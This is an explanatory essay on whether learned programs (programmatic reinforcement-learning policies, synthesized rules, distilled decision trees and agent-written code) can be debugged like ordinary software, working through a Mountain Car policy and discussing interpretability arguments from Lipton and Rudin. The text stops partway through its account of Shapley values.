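# Learned programs as explainable AI: can they be debugged like ordinary software?

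## What is a learned program, and what would debugging it involve?

Most of today's prominent AI systems are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. The arithmetic is governed by numbers called weights, which a training procedure adjusts gradually until the outputs are good. A large network has billions of weights, and a person could read them all without learning what the network will do.

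A learned program also comes from a learning or search procedure, but the procedure produces code: a few lines of Python, a list of rules, or a decision tree (a series of yes/no questions that ends in an answer). Advocates argue that people can read, test and repair such code with ordinary software tools, whereas a network needs a separate method to explain it after training. In *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*, a survey of the field, Chaudhuri describes interpreting such a model as reading its code step by step and knowing what the language's basic operations mean.

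Program synthesis is the task of automatically finding a program that satisfies a user's intent, expressed as a specification (Gulwani, Polozov and Singh, *Program Synthesis*). The specification may be a logical formula, a set of input-output examples, or a reward that the program should earn. Solar-Lezama (2018), in the lecture notes *Introduction to Program Synthesis*, treats machine learning as the special case in which the specification consists of data. The notes also raise a problem that matters for debugging, which is that several programs may satisfy the same specification, and the specification alone cannot determine which one the user wanted. For example, two programs can produce the same outputs on every example in the specification but different outputs on all other inputs.

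A synthesizer usually writes programs in a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language made for one kind of task. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026) use a very small one in *DiPRL*. A program in it is either a single action or a statement of the form "if B then A else E", where A is an action, E is another program, and B checks whether a weighted sum of measurements is above zero. With this language they learned a controller for CartPole, a standard exercise in balancing a pole on a moving cart. The controller is one if-statement with five numbers, and it earns the maximum score. It is a programmatic policy, which means that the agent's rule for picking an action in each state (its policy) is written as a program. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that because the language has no loops, their method may settle on a readable program that performs worse when the best strategy needs a loop.

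### A policy for Mountain Car

Mountain Car is another standard exercise. A car sits in a valley between two hills and has to reach a flag on the right-hand one, but its engine is too weak to drive straight up. Gymnasium is a widely used library of such tasks, and according to its *Mountain Car* page, the policy receives the car's position and velocity at each step. The bottom of the valley is at about −0.52 and the flag is at 0.5. A negative velocity means the car is moving left. The policy can push left, push right or leave the engine off. Each step lowers the score by one point, and the run ends after 200 steps if the car has not reached the flag.

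Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, print a complete policy for this task. It computes three scores and takes the action with the highest. With descriptive names in place of the original `y0`, `s[0]` and so on, the three lines are:

```
left  =  0.969*position - 30.830*velocity + 0.575
coast = -0.205*position + 22.592*velocity - 0.630
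right = -0.763*position +  8.237*velocity + 0.054
```

The strategy isn't obvious from the numbers, but we can look for it by trying some states. When the car is near the bottom, at −0.5, and moving right at 0.02, the left score is −0.4845 − 0.6166 + 0.575, which is −0.526. The coast score is −0.076 and the right score is 0.600, so the policy pushes right. At the same position with the velocity reversed to −0.02, the scores are 0.707 for left, −0.979 for coast and 0.271 for right, so the policy pushes left.

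In both states the car gets a push in the direction it is already moving, as a child does when working a swing. Each pass through the valley adds speed until the car has enough to clear the hill. In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2020) give the same kind of rule as the known solution to Mountain Car, which is to accelerate in the current direction of travel and act at random when the velocity is zero.

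Although all of the code was visible, working out what it meant took a dozen multiplications. It also required Gymnasium's documentation, because nothing in the code itself establishes that `s[1]` is a velocity and that action 2 is a push to the right. Kohler and colleagues also print a version of the program that uses a single `predict` command to call the policy from a saved file. That version runs just as well, but reading it reveals nothing about how the policy works. The open version is plainly better for inspection, but somebody still has to do the arithmetic to understand it.

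### Debugging it

In the textbook chapter *Debugging*, Ko distinguishes three meanings of the word "bug". A defect is a piece of code that may cause behaviour contrary to the requirements. A fault is the wrong internal state that the defect produces when the program runs, and a failure is the wrong behaviour that results. Debugging starts from a failure and searches backwards for the defect.

To notice a failure, somebody needs a test oracle, which is a way to decide whether the output on a given input is right. Barr, Harman and colleagues observe in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* that most testers have no formal specification and end up checking behaviour by hand. Mountain Car has two readily available oracles, and they disagree. One is the 200-step limit, which applies to whole runs. Starting at rest from −0.5, the policy swings the car right to about −0.27, then left to about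 −1.0, and then up to the flag after roughly 115 steps, so it passes comfortably. The other is the rule about pushing with the motion, which applies to single actions. Bignold and colleagues used knowledge of the best action in this way to score the advice that people gave to a learning agent. When the car is at −0.5 and drifting left at only 0.005, the policy scores left at 0.245, coast at −0.640 and right at 0.394, so it breaks the rule by pushing right, against the motion.

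It is unclear whether this is a defect. By Ko's definition, a program has defects only to the extent that its requirements are clear, and here they are not. Each step subtracts a point from the score, so turning the car round early, once it has enough speed for the final climb, may well be better than riding each swing to its end. No programmer's intention can settle the question either, because Kohler and colleagues produce their compact policies by distillation, which means training them to imitate a neural network. Comparing the policy with the network in the same state would show only whether the copy is faithful. The rest of this example assumes that the policy is required to always push in the direction the car is moving.

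The failure is then easy to reproduce because the policy has no memory and no randomness, so the inputs −0.5 and −0.005 trigger it every time. Programmers normally then reduce the input to the smallest one that still triggers the failure, but with only two numbers there is little to remove. Reproducing a failure would be harder for an agent that acted on its last thousand observations, since a tester would need to record and replay all of them.

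The next step is to trace the decision. Pausing a debugger after the third line shows the three scores, and splitting them into their terms shows where the decision came from. The velocity terms favour left over right by 0.195 and the constants favour left by 0.521, but the position terms favour right by 0.866, so right wins by 0.150. The trace is informative because each term belongs to a quantity that a person can name. If the inputs were a thousand unlabelled features, the debugger would show the same kind of numbers, but they would not be useful.

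To locate the fault, subtract the right score from the left one. The policy prefers left to right exactly when

1.732 × position − 39.067 × velocity + 0.521 > 0.

Without the first and last terms, this would be the required rule, because only the sign of the velocity would matter. Those two terms cancel at a position of about −0.30. Further left, they favour pushing right, so at −0.5 the policy pushes left only if the car is moving left faster than about 0.0088. Zeller, in *Scientific Debugging*, says a diagnosis should explain the failure and also predict new observations. This diagnosis explains the failure and predicts an opposite error on the far side of the valley, where the policy would push left against a car that is moving right. At position 0.45 and velocity 0.03, with the car a step or two from the flag, the scores are 0.086 for left, −0.044 for coast and −0.042 for right, and the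 policy does push left.

In the standard picture, which Zeller sets out in the slides *Fixing the Defect*, a programmer makes an error in the code, the error corrupts the program's state, and the corruption spreads until it causes a failure. Here, however, no single line is wrong, because fitting produced all nine of these numbers together and the misbehaviour comes from how they balance.

This makes the repair awkward. The obvious edit is to raise the constant in the left score from 0.575 to 0.735, which is just enough to correct the failing case. The last step, rerunning old tests, shows what else the edit changed. The table omits the coast score because it is never the highest in these five states.

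| Position | Velocity | Left score, before | Left score, after | Right score | Action, before | Action, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.02 | −0.526 | −0.366 | 0.600 | right | right |
| −0.5 | −0.02 | 0.707 | 0.867 | 0.271 | left | left |
| −0.5 | −0.005 | 0.245 | 0.405 | 0.394 | right | left |
| −0.3 | 0.004 | 0.161 | 0.321 | 0.316 | right | left |
| 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.086 | 0.246 | −0.042 | left | left |

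After the edit, the third row meets the requirement. The fourth met it before but now fails, which programmers call a regression, and the fifth still fails, by a wider margin. A local repair requires parts that can be changed separately. The constant is not such a part because it enters the left score in every state, so changing it moves the boundary between left and right everywhere. Rerunning tests also requires that someone kept them, along with the right answers. A suite that checked only whether the car reached the flag might have passed both versions.

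A programmer could instead put two conditions in front of the three lines, to push left when the velocity is negative and right when it is positive. That meets the requirement, but the learned numbers then have almost no effect. The same conditions would work equally well in front of a neural network. Ko cites a study of bug fixes in open-source operating systems in which 27% of the incorrect fixes came from developers who had never read the files they changed. Nobody wrote the learned program, so everyone who tries to repair it starts out unfamiliar with it.

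### What "interpretable" can mean

Lipton (2016) argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that people use "interpretable" for several different properties. On that view, we can't say whether the Mountain Car policy is interpretable until we choose a definition.

One of them is simulatability, which a model has if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. The Mountain Car policy qualifies because each action takes six multiplications, six additions or subtractions and two comparisons. Lipton points out that working out one answer can take a very different amount of effort from reading the whole model. For example, a large decision tree may have thousands of branches, while a single decision may use ten of them.

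A program is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The policy does less well by this standard. Position and velocity are clear, but nobody can say what 0.969 stands for, and its effect depends on the other numbers. Lipton warns that the weights of a linear model can change sign with the choice of inputs. For example, vaccination can appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the inputs also show who is old or immunodeficient. Programs built from named operations can do better. Chaudhuri describes one that detects when laboratory mice are sniffing each other. It classifies them as sniffing if the distance between them is small, or else if the difference between their accelerations is small. It was right 87% of the time, compared with 89% for a neural network.

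Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure rather than the model it produces. One can prove that training a linear model will converge on a unique solution, but nobody can guarantee this in advance for deep networks. A policy that imitates a network gets only part of the benefit, because the proof covers the final fit and not how the network learned the behaviour.

These three are forms of transparency. Lipton contrasts them with post-hoc explanation, an account of the model's behaviour produced after training, which may not describe how the model works. Such an account can be plausible but misleading. "Push with the motion" is a post-hoc explanation of the Mountain Car policy. It summarises the policy well, but it is false for a car that drifts left slowly through the valley. So a program can need explaining too, and the explanation can be wrong, but the program makes the error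 easy to catch. In this case, catching it meant checking one more state, which took three more sums.

Lipton concluded that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, because a large enough one can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

### Three separate claims

The case for learned programs as explainable AI runs together three claims that need different evidence.

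The weakest claim is that a program can be traced, meaning that a person can run it, stop it and look at the values inside. Strictly speaking, neural networks can be traced too, since they are also sequences of operations on a computer. The advantage of a learned program therefore depends on whether the person looking at the values can understand them.

Verifying a program means proving that it meets a specification on every input, including those nobody tried. "Whenever the car is moving left, push left" is one such specification, and the state (−0.5, −0.005) is a counterexample, an input for which the program violates it. For three linear formulas, a computer can find such inputs by solving inequalities. "From every permitted starting point, reach the flag within 200 steps" is much harder to check because it also involves the physics of the hill, applied at each of up to 200 steps. Neither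 proof would require a person to understand the policy, and each would be only as useful as its specification.

Neither a trace nor a proof can establish the third claim, that people can understand the program. *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* (2026) adopts the definition that a policy is interpretable to the extent that a human can understand, explain and predict its behaviour. Testing this requires experiments with people, which papers that propose new kinds of readable policy do not always run. Hu and colleagues leave that evaluation to future work, and warn that users may trust a policy too much because its syntax is readable, even though nobody has checked its behaviour.

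## How are programs learned?

The Mountain Car policy was awkward to repair because fitting had set all its numbers together. Other learning methods produce different code, since the method largely determines how long a program is, where its names come from and how far its parts can be separated.

### Searching a small language

The most direct method is to list every program that the DSL allows, shortest first, and test each one. *Scheduling That Speaks* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026), by the same team as *DiPRL*, presents a language whose programs are easy to count and uses it for job shop scheduling, the problem of deciding which job each machine in a factory should work on next so that the whole batch finishes early. As in DiPRL's language, a program is either a single action or an if-statement whose condition B tests a weighted sum. Here the actions are five rules of thumb that factories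 already use, such as "shortest processing time". Each sum combines five measurements and a constant, and both branches can hold further if-statements.

Ignoring the weights, there are 5 possible program structures with no if-statements. One level of if-statement adds 25 more, because each branch can hold any of the 5 rules, which makes 30 in total. Each further level squares the previous total and adds 5.

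Many of these candidates are duplicates that a search can prune. If both branches hold the same rule of thumb, the if-statement does nothing. Swapping the two branches and reversing the sign of every weight in B also changes nothing, except when the sum is exactly zero, so the search can keep just one program from each such pair. With this pruning, n candidates at one level produce n(n + 1)/2 at the next.

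| Levels of if-statement allowed | Candidates | Candidates after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 30 | 15 |
| 2 | 905 | 120 |
| 3 | 819,030 | 7,260 |
| 4 | about 671 billion | about 26 million |

Pruning helps enormously, but it delays the explosion in the number of candidate programs by only a level or so. Chaudhuri describes two standard ways to organise such a search. A bottom-up search combines small complete programs into larger ones. A top-down search starts with an incomplete program and fills in the gaps, and it abandons a partial program once it can prove that no completion will meet the specification. This is hard to prove when the specification is only a reward, because an incomplete scheduling program has no score. Every condition also has six weights, and each setting of them needs a trial.

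For these reasons, the scheduling method starts from one program and makes random changes to its structure instead of enumerating programs. It tunes the weights of each variant with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose which settings to try next. The best variant becomes the new starting point. One program found this way has two levels of if-statement. In the version below, LD is the balance of load between machines, AM and AO are the shares of machines and operations that are available, and JD and ST are two measures of how evenly the remaining time is spread.

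```
if 1.00 + 0.79*LD - 0.84*AM + 1.20*AO - 0.84*JD - 1.84*ST > 0:
    use "most work remaining"
elif -1.11 - 0.24*LD + 1.66*AM + 1.35*AO - 1.98*JD + 1.46*ST > 0:
    use "least operations remaining"
else:
    use "shortest processing time"
```

The language's designers chose all of the meaningful names here. The search produced the arrangement and the twelve weights. A factory planner can easily see which three rules the program may apply and that it never uses the other two. To find out when it applies each of the three, the planner has to do the same kind of arithmetic as in Mountain Car.

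Some systems also extend the language as they learn. DreamCoder, which Chaudhuri describes, solves a set of problems, looks for fragments that recur in the solutions, and adds them to a library. It built up much of basic vector algebra this way when working on formulas from physics. The library makes later programs shorter, but a reader has to learn it as well, and somebody has to recognise that a particular fragment is a dot product.

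### Training a blend of programs

Local search is inefficient because it uses little information from each trial beyond the final score. Neural networks learn more from the same experience because gradient descent uses estimates of how a small change to each weight would affect the result. It can't adjust a program's structure in this way, because an if-statement is either there or not.

Differentiable relaxation avoids this problem by training a weighted blend of many programs. The method assigns a probability to each option the grammar allows at a given point, such as an action or a further if-statement. It also softens the conditions, so a state near the boundary may follow one branch with weight 0.7 and the other with weight 0.3. The blended policy outputs the weighted sum of the programs' actions. Gradient descent can then train the programs' structure and numerical parameters at the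 same time.

The blend must eventually be reduced to a single program, and *DiPRL* shows how this can go wrong. An earlier method picks the most probable program halfway through training, discards the rest and trains only that one further. In a task with a simulated four-legged robot, performance fell sharply when the other programs were discarded and did not recover in the second half of training. If the most probable program holds only 60% of the weight, choosing it removes the other 40% of the blend, along with whatever that part had learned.

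DiPRL sharpens the choices during training instead. It adds a penalty on the entropy H = −Σ p log p, where each p is the probability of one possible program structure. H is zero when a single structure has all the probability. The final choice discards at most 1 − e^(−H) of the blend, which is less than 5% at H = 0.05. The target for H is small but positive because a target of zero could lock in a poor program before training had explored the alternatives. Other researchers have trained transformers, the networks behind language models, under constraints that let them convert the result into Python. They call the result a Transformer Program.

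The final code is a chain of if-statements because the DiPRL language allows nothing else. Relaxation makes the search faster, but it adds no names to the code, and each condition still combines every input.

### Learning logical rules from examples

Inductive logic programming produces rules in the style of Prolog, a language in which a program is a set of logical statements. The user supplies examples of a relation, counterexamples where it does not hold, and background predicates, which are relations already defined for the system. Many systems also need meta-rules, which are templates for the rules they can produce.

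Suppose the system has data on who is whose mother or father, and the user wants a definition of "grandparent". One useful meta-rule is a chain: P holds between A and B if Q holds between A and some C, and R holds between C and B. The system fills in Q and R with relations from that data. With only "mother" and "father" available, a full definition would take four rules, one for each kind of grandparent, such as a father's mother.

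A system that can invent predicates needs only three. If a second meta-rule allows one relation to copy another, the system can write this program, in which `:-` means "if" and the comma between two conditions means "and":

```
grandparent(A,B) :- inv1(A,C), inv1(C,B).
inv1(A,B) :- mother(A,B).
inv1(A,B) :- father(A,B).
```

The invented relation `inv1` is "parent", but the system can't supply that name, so a person has to work it out from the last two lines. Otherwise, this is some of the most readable code these methods produce, because each rule makes sense by itself and every other name comes from the background predicates.

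The learned program depends heavily on the examples. These systems usually choose the shortest program that fits, so if every grandparent in the examples happened to be a woman, the system would return a two-rule definition of "grandmother" under the name `grandparent`. The misleading name would make this mistake harder to notice. The approach also works best with clean facts about named things. A single mislabelled example can rule out the correct program unless the system tolerates errors, and somebody must first turn raw measurements, such as a car's velocity, into predicates.

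### Imitating a neural network

For control tasks, distilling a trained network into a program is often easier than searching for a program directly. The obvious method is to train the program on a recording of what the network does, but the program will make mistakes that take it to states the network never visited. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a program that steers a simulated car into a wall. The network never does this, so a recording of its driving doesn't show what to do when the car is about to hit a wall.

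DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", solves this by asking the network for advice about the program's own mistakes:

1. Run the network and record each state with the action it chose.
2. Train a program on the recorded pairs.
3. Run the program and record the states it reaches.
4. Ask the network what it would have done in those states, and add the answers to the data.
5. Return to step 2, and after enough rounds keep the best program.

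This procedure counts every mistake equally, which can be a poor guide to how well a student performs. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) illustrates the problem with a corridor. The expert walks left and, near the end, steps down to collect a large prize. One student always walks left, so it agrees with the expert everywhere except where it should step down, and it wins nothing. Another student always walks right. It disagrees with the expert almost everywhere but reaches a different prize worth nearly as much. Counting disagreements would rank the first student far above the second.

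Their method, VIPER, therefore weights each state by how much a mistake there could cost. It uses a variant of DAgger called Q-DAgger, with the weight

w(s) = V\*(s) − min over a of Q\*(s, a).

Q\*(s, a) is the total reward the expert would collect if it took action a in state s and then carried on as usual. V\*(s) is the total if it chose every action itself. Suppose the expert's action leads to 100 points in each of two states, while the worst action leads to 0 in the first and 98 in the second. The weights are the differences, 100 and 2, so VIPER is 50 times as likely to draw the first state when it samples data for the next decision tree. The weight assumes the worst action because the actual loss depends on which action the tree would choose, and the tree has not been trained yet.

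For the video game Pong, VIPER found a tree that plays perfectly with 769 nodes, about a tenth of the 7,967 that DAgger needed. Bastani and colleagues wanted small trees mainly because software can verify them more quickly, but small trees are also easier to read. Even so, a 769-node tree contains 384 yes/no questions. A tree that scored 20 of a possible 21 points needed only 127 nodes, about a sixth as many as the perfect player. Size also varies with the task. Three nodes were enough to balance a pole on a cart, but controlling a simulated running robot took 9,757, and that tree still scored slightly lower than the network it imitated. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that smaller trees could perform as well as VIPER's.

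Each question in such a tree compares one input with a threshold, so it is easy to understand if the input has a name. In Pong, the network played from images, while the tree received measurements, such as the ball's position, that other code had extracted. The learning procedure chose the thresholds and the order of the questions to separate the training data, and was not required to group the questions into recognisable strategies.

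#### Imitation within a sketch

Verma and colleagues give the program more structure in advance. Their method, neurally directed program search, takes a trained network and a sketch, which is a program with gaps. For a racing simulator, the sketch is a program that switches between PID controllers. These are standard control formulas that respond to the current error, the sum of recent errors and the error's rate of change. The method has to find the switching conditions and all of the numbers.

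The algorithm first generates a pool of programs that behave like the network and keeps the one that drives best. It then runs that program for a lap, records what the network would have done at each moment, and adds those actions to its data, much as DAgger does. Next it tries programs with a similar structure, giving priority to short ones, and tunes their numbers to match the network. It repeats these steps until the driving reward stops improving, using imitation only to guide the search.

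One of the resulting programs controls acceleration. With descriptive names and the repeated parts combined, it comes to this:

```
target = 0.44 if abs(track_position) < 0.001 else 0.40
error  = target - engine_speed
accelerate = 3.97*error + 0.01*sum_of_recent_errors
             + 48.79*(previous_engine_speed - engine_speed)
```

The program has access to 29 sensors and uses two. An engineer who knows PID controllers can quickly see that it holds the engine at a steady speed, which is slightly higher when the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track. Most of that clarity comes from the sketch, which the search also needed. When Verma and colleagues removed the sketch, twelve hours of searching produced no program that could finish the race on either of two tracks. The same happened when they removed the step that gathers advice about the program's own driving.

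The program was slower than the network, taking about 62 seconds a lap against 54 on the easier track and 159 against 110 on the harder one. The sketch may be unable to express what the network does. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) calls this the representation gap and describes a later method, PROPEL, that keeps the network close to what a program could copy.

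People reading learned code can't assume that each condition is there for a reason, as they usually can with a programmer's code, because a search may include one that makes almost no difference. When Verma and colleagues banned if-statements, the lap time on the easier track rose by only 0.04 seconds.

### Programs written by language models

A language model trained on millions of programs can suggest more sensible programs than a random search would. *Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses such suggestions to give its search a better starting point. It tests this in Karel, a language that controls a robot on a grid with commands such as `move` and `pickMarker` and checks such as `frontIsClear`. Earlier methods needed tens of millions of program runs to solve tasks in Karel.

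The user describes the task in English, and the model writes a solution in Python, which it writes far better than Karel. A converter then translates the Python into Karel. Hill climbing improves the program by replacing random pieces and keeping any change that earns more reward. It examines more variants at each step as the search goes on. Because the final program is in Karel, it has no variables and defines no functions. The translation preserves the model's plan but removes most of its influence on the style of the code.

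In other methods, the model writes ordinary Python and keeps revising it based on test results. *Code Evolution for Control* starts with a population of programs, scores them, and asks the model for new versions of the best ones. *AutoHarness* (2026) applies a similar cycle of writing and testing to 16 single-player text games. It took 89 rounds on average to produce a program that plays without further help from a language model. The programs beat GPT-5.2 on its high reasoning setting in three games, tied in eight and lost in five. Playing the games with the GPT-5.2 models cost about $640, while running the finished programs cost almost nothing.

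#### Coding agents

A coding agent is a language model that can also run programs, read the results and edit files. In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Weng (2026) asked OpenAI's agent Codex to play the video game Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks. Simply asking for a strategy gave mediocre results. Weng then asked the agent to maintain a system with records of every trial, video replays and tests.

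An early version scored 387. It returned the ball reliably, but the ball had settled into a loop that hit no more bricks. After inspecting the replay, the agent added a rule to aim slightly off target when no reward had arrived for a long time. That raised the score to 507. A correction for fast, low balls raised it to 839, and some adjustments for the last bricks raised it to 864, the maximum.

This history is visible in the code. The first rule checks whether `steps_since_reward` has reached `stuck_trigger_steps`, and a programmer can guess its purpose from the names alone. Neither VIPER nor Bayesian optimisation could have produced those names. The late adjustments are harder to follow. One applies only when the score is at least 432 and the ball is low on the screen, and shifts the paddle's assumed position by 2. Without the records, a reader would struggle to work out that this compensates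 for a one-step delay.

Weng warns that a system that only accumulates such patches will become "a big ball of mud" that nobody dares to touch. Readable code can also contain very little strategy. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game that requires long-term planning, one run scored 400 points with a fixed sequence of 86 moves that used almost no information from the game.

In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave Codex the environment's source code as well, so the agent, running GPT-6 Astra, could read the rules of each task before writing a policy. Its programs beat standard model-free reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error without a model of its environment, on 15 of 16 tasks, and usually needed far less experience. In a grid world where the agent must use a key to open a door, it reached the target after 1,789 steps,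 compared with 400,000 for DreamerV3, a method that trains a network to predict its environment. Access to the source code explains only part of these results. Without it, the agent did worse on eight of the tasks, better on three and equally well on five.

One of the programs controls soldiers in the strategy game *StarCraft*. It contains the line `kite = danger < 2.8 or (tick-last_shot < 4 and danger < 5.7)`. "Kiting" means retreating between attacks, and `danger` is the distance to the nearest enemy that fights at close range, so a soldier retreats if such an enemy is very close, or if it is fairly close and the soldier has just fired. But a few lines earlier, the program identifies those enemies with `r[6] > .5`, which readers can't understand without the comment beside it. Comments have no effect when the program runs, so they can be wrong without causing a failure.

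An agent that can write any Python can write Python that is hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues gave the agent ten recorded runs of a simulated running robot and did not let it experiment. It produced a kernel ridge regression, a statistical formula that computes each action by comparing the current state with recorded ones. The code is short and familiar, but reading it reveals little about how the robot runs, because the fitted numbers determine the behaviour.

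These programs can also be much longer than the ones a DSL permits. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *EvoPolicyGym*, gave four coding agents 128 practice episodes on each of 16 tasks and measured the code of the best policies. On tasks that mainly required tuning, the programs from GPT-5.5 averaged 8.5 functions and 8.6 branches. On tasks that required the program to interpret images or plan a route, they averaged 30 functions, 68 branches and 13 loops. Length did not guarantee quality, since the programs from MiniMax-M3 averaged 38 branches on this harder group but performed only a little better than random actions.

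On the tuning tasks, 61% of GPT-5.5's edits that kept the program's structure produced a new best score, compared with 38% of its structural edits. On the harder tasks, almost all of its edits were structural. A program for one of those tasks has therefore usually been restructured many times, and the final version may contain remnants of earlier ideas.

### Programs that call neural networks

Some tasks are hard to solve with ordinary code. Weng could not imagine an agent solving ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects in photographs, in pure Python. Neurosymbolic programs handle such tasks by combining ordinary code with functions that are neural networks. For example, a network might identify the objects in an image, and an if-statement might then select an action based on them.

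Learning such a program means finding both the code and the weights of the networks. Chaudhuri describes the simplest approach, which is to search for a structure, train the networks inside it by gradient descent, test the whole program, and move on to the next structure. The HOUDINI system works this way. It checks types to rule out structures whose parts don't fit together, and saves the trained networks in a library for later programs to reuse.

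The neural parts make the program more capable and harder to read. In *Large Language Models are Interpretable Learners*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2024) try to avoid this trade-off by giving a language model plain-English instructions for every neural part. Their programs are decision trees in which each question is a prompt. The method builds a tree by having a language model summarise the rules that seem to separate labelled examples. It then sorts the examples by the model's answers, finds the branch with the most errors, and repeats the process there. If the examples come from a game released after most models were trained, the resulting program might describe how to tell imaginary creatures apart by their appearance.

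A person can read such a tree from top to bottom without doing any arithmetic, unlike the scheduling program. But the prompt only asks the model to judge a picture, and if the model misjudges it, the English instruction may still be correct. A debugger that steps through the program will show the picture going in and the wrong answer coming out, with nothing readable in between.

The code surrounding a network can at least limit the damage. Chaudhuri describes policies that use a short, readable formula whenever a safety check passes and call a network otherwise. A verifier can check such a policy by assuming the network might return any output. If the program is safe for every possible output, it is safe with the real network, and nobody has to understand the network to establish this.

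## Why prefer a program to an explained neural network?

Learning a program usually takes more effort than training a network, and distillation can't begin until somebody already has a network that works. That person could simply keep the network and use a separate tool to explain its decisions. The argument for switching to a program goes roughly like this:

1. The learned program is the model, so anyone who reads it is reading exactly what runs.
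2. It works in discrete steps, so a person can stop it anywhere and see what it has computed so far.
3. Programmers already have tools for objects of this kind, including debuggers, test suites and verifiers.
4. People can understand a network only through a separate account, which is approximate.
5. Therefore, faults are easier to find in a learned program than in an explained network.

The case for preferring a program combines points from several authors. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues against relying on separate explanations of black-box models, mostly in favor of short rule lists and scoring systems. Chaudhuri's survey of neurosymbolic programming adds that programs can be read step by step and verified. In *Synthesis and Library Learning*, Eberhardinger, Maucher and Maghsudi (2023) call programs "inherently interpretable"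 and propose following an agent's decision through the program's call graph, which shows which function called which.

Only the claim that the program is the model is true by definition, and only if the program is what runs. Code consists of discrete steps, but whether they mean anything to a reader depends on the program. Stepping through the three lines of the Mountain Car policy explained little until somebody did the algebra. Programmers built debuggers for code that people write, and how well they work on learned code is an empirical question. The claim about networks is also empirical, and the evidence on it has changed a great deal since 2018. Because the conclusion is a comparison, it depends as much on how well people can find faults in networks as on anything about programs.

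### Rudin's case against explanations

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second model that reproduces most of the first model's behaviour. The explanation must be wrong on some inputs, because if it always matched the network, people could run it instead and wouldn't need the network. An explanation that agrees with the network 90% of the time is wrong on one input in ten, and the user usually can't tell which ones.

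Even close agreement may mislead, since two models can reach the same answers from different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race helped to predict them, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may be a nonlinear function of age and criminal history, which are both correlated with race in the data. The linear model can't show which account is right, so a programmer who trusted it might search for a use of race that isn't there. Rudin suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions".

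The alternative on offer is a rule list that an algorithm called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everybody else it predicts no arrest. Its error rates on the Florida data are similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. CORELS keeps its lists short by minimising

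(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

With λ at 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be included. The algorithm found the best possible list for this dataset in under a minute.

A judge can read the whole list and notice what is missing, such as the seriousness of the current crime. COMPAS also leaves that out, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know. People also make fewer clerical mistakes with short models. If people mistype 1% of entries independently, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99^130). Adding an explanation to a complicated model doesn't remove any of these problems, and Rudin observes that engineers then have to troubleshoot two models.

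The most direct evidence that readable models help with debugging comes from Rudin's work on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid. On a fixed dataset, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Performance improved much more when the researchers read the models, noticed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose, and reprocessed the data. This is an account of one project, not a controlled comparison.

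The COMPAS example only partly supports preferring programs to neural networks. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, so it isn't a machine learning model, and Rudin says it would be interpretable if its owner published it. The contrast with the rule list is therefore partly between an open model and a secret one. Rudin's examples also come mostly from tables of data with meaningful columns, and Rudin accepts that interpretable models take more computation and expertise to build. One of the paper's proposals would bar black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists, but it doesn't address what to do when the program performs worse.

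The argument from fidelity shows that an explanation can't fully replace the model, but an incomplete explanation can still lead someone to a bug. Programmers routinely rely on crash reports, which leave out nearly everything the program did. Rudin mentions a network for reading X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of equipment and had nothing to do with the patient's health. Rudin writes that an interpretable model would have exposed this, "or even an explainable model". Researchers can test how often explanations expose such problems.

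### How feature attribution works

The most common explanations for individual decisions are feature attributions, which score each input by how much it contributed. Two methods have been especially influential.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, fits a simple model around one decision. It makes many random variations of the input x, runs the network f on each of them, and gives more weight to the variations that are most similar to x. It then looks for the simple model g that minimises

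L(f, g, Z, Π) + Ω(g).

Here Z is the set of variations and Π holds their similarity weights. L measures how much g and f disagree on the variations, and Ω penalizes complexity. Usually g is a linear formula with a few inputs, and its coefficients are the explanation.

LIME's explanation of the Mountain Car policy depends heavily on the range of variations someone chooses. At position −0.5 and velocity −0.005, the policy pushes right although the car is drifting left. Suppose LIME changes the position by at most 0.01 and the velocity by at most 0.003. The policy pushes right in all these states, so g has no difference to model and gives both inputs a coefficient of zero. A wider range includes states where the policy pushes left, and then both inputs matter. Each explanation is accurate for its own range.

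Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a payoff fairly among the players. Lundberg and Lee popularised them for machine learning in 2017 with a method called SHAP. Each input counts as a player. For a set of inputs S, v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have their real values and the others have a baseline value, such as their average. With N as the set of all n inputs, the contribution of input i is

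φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

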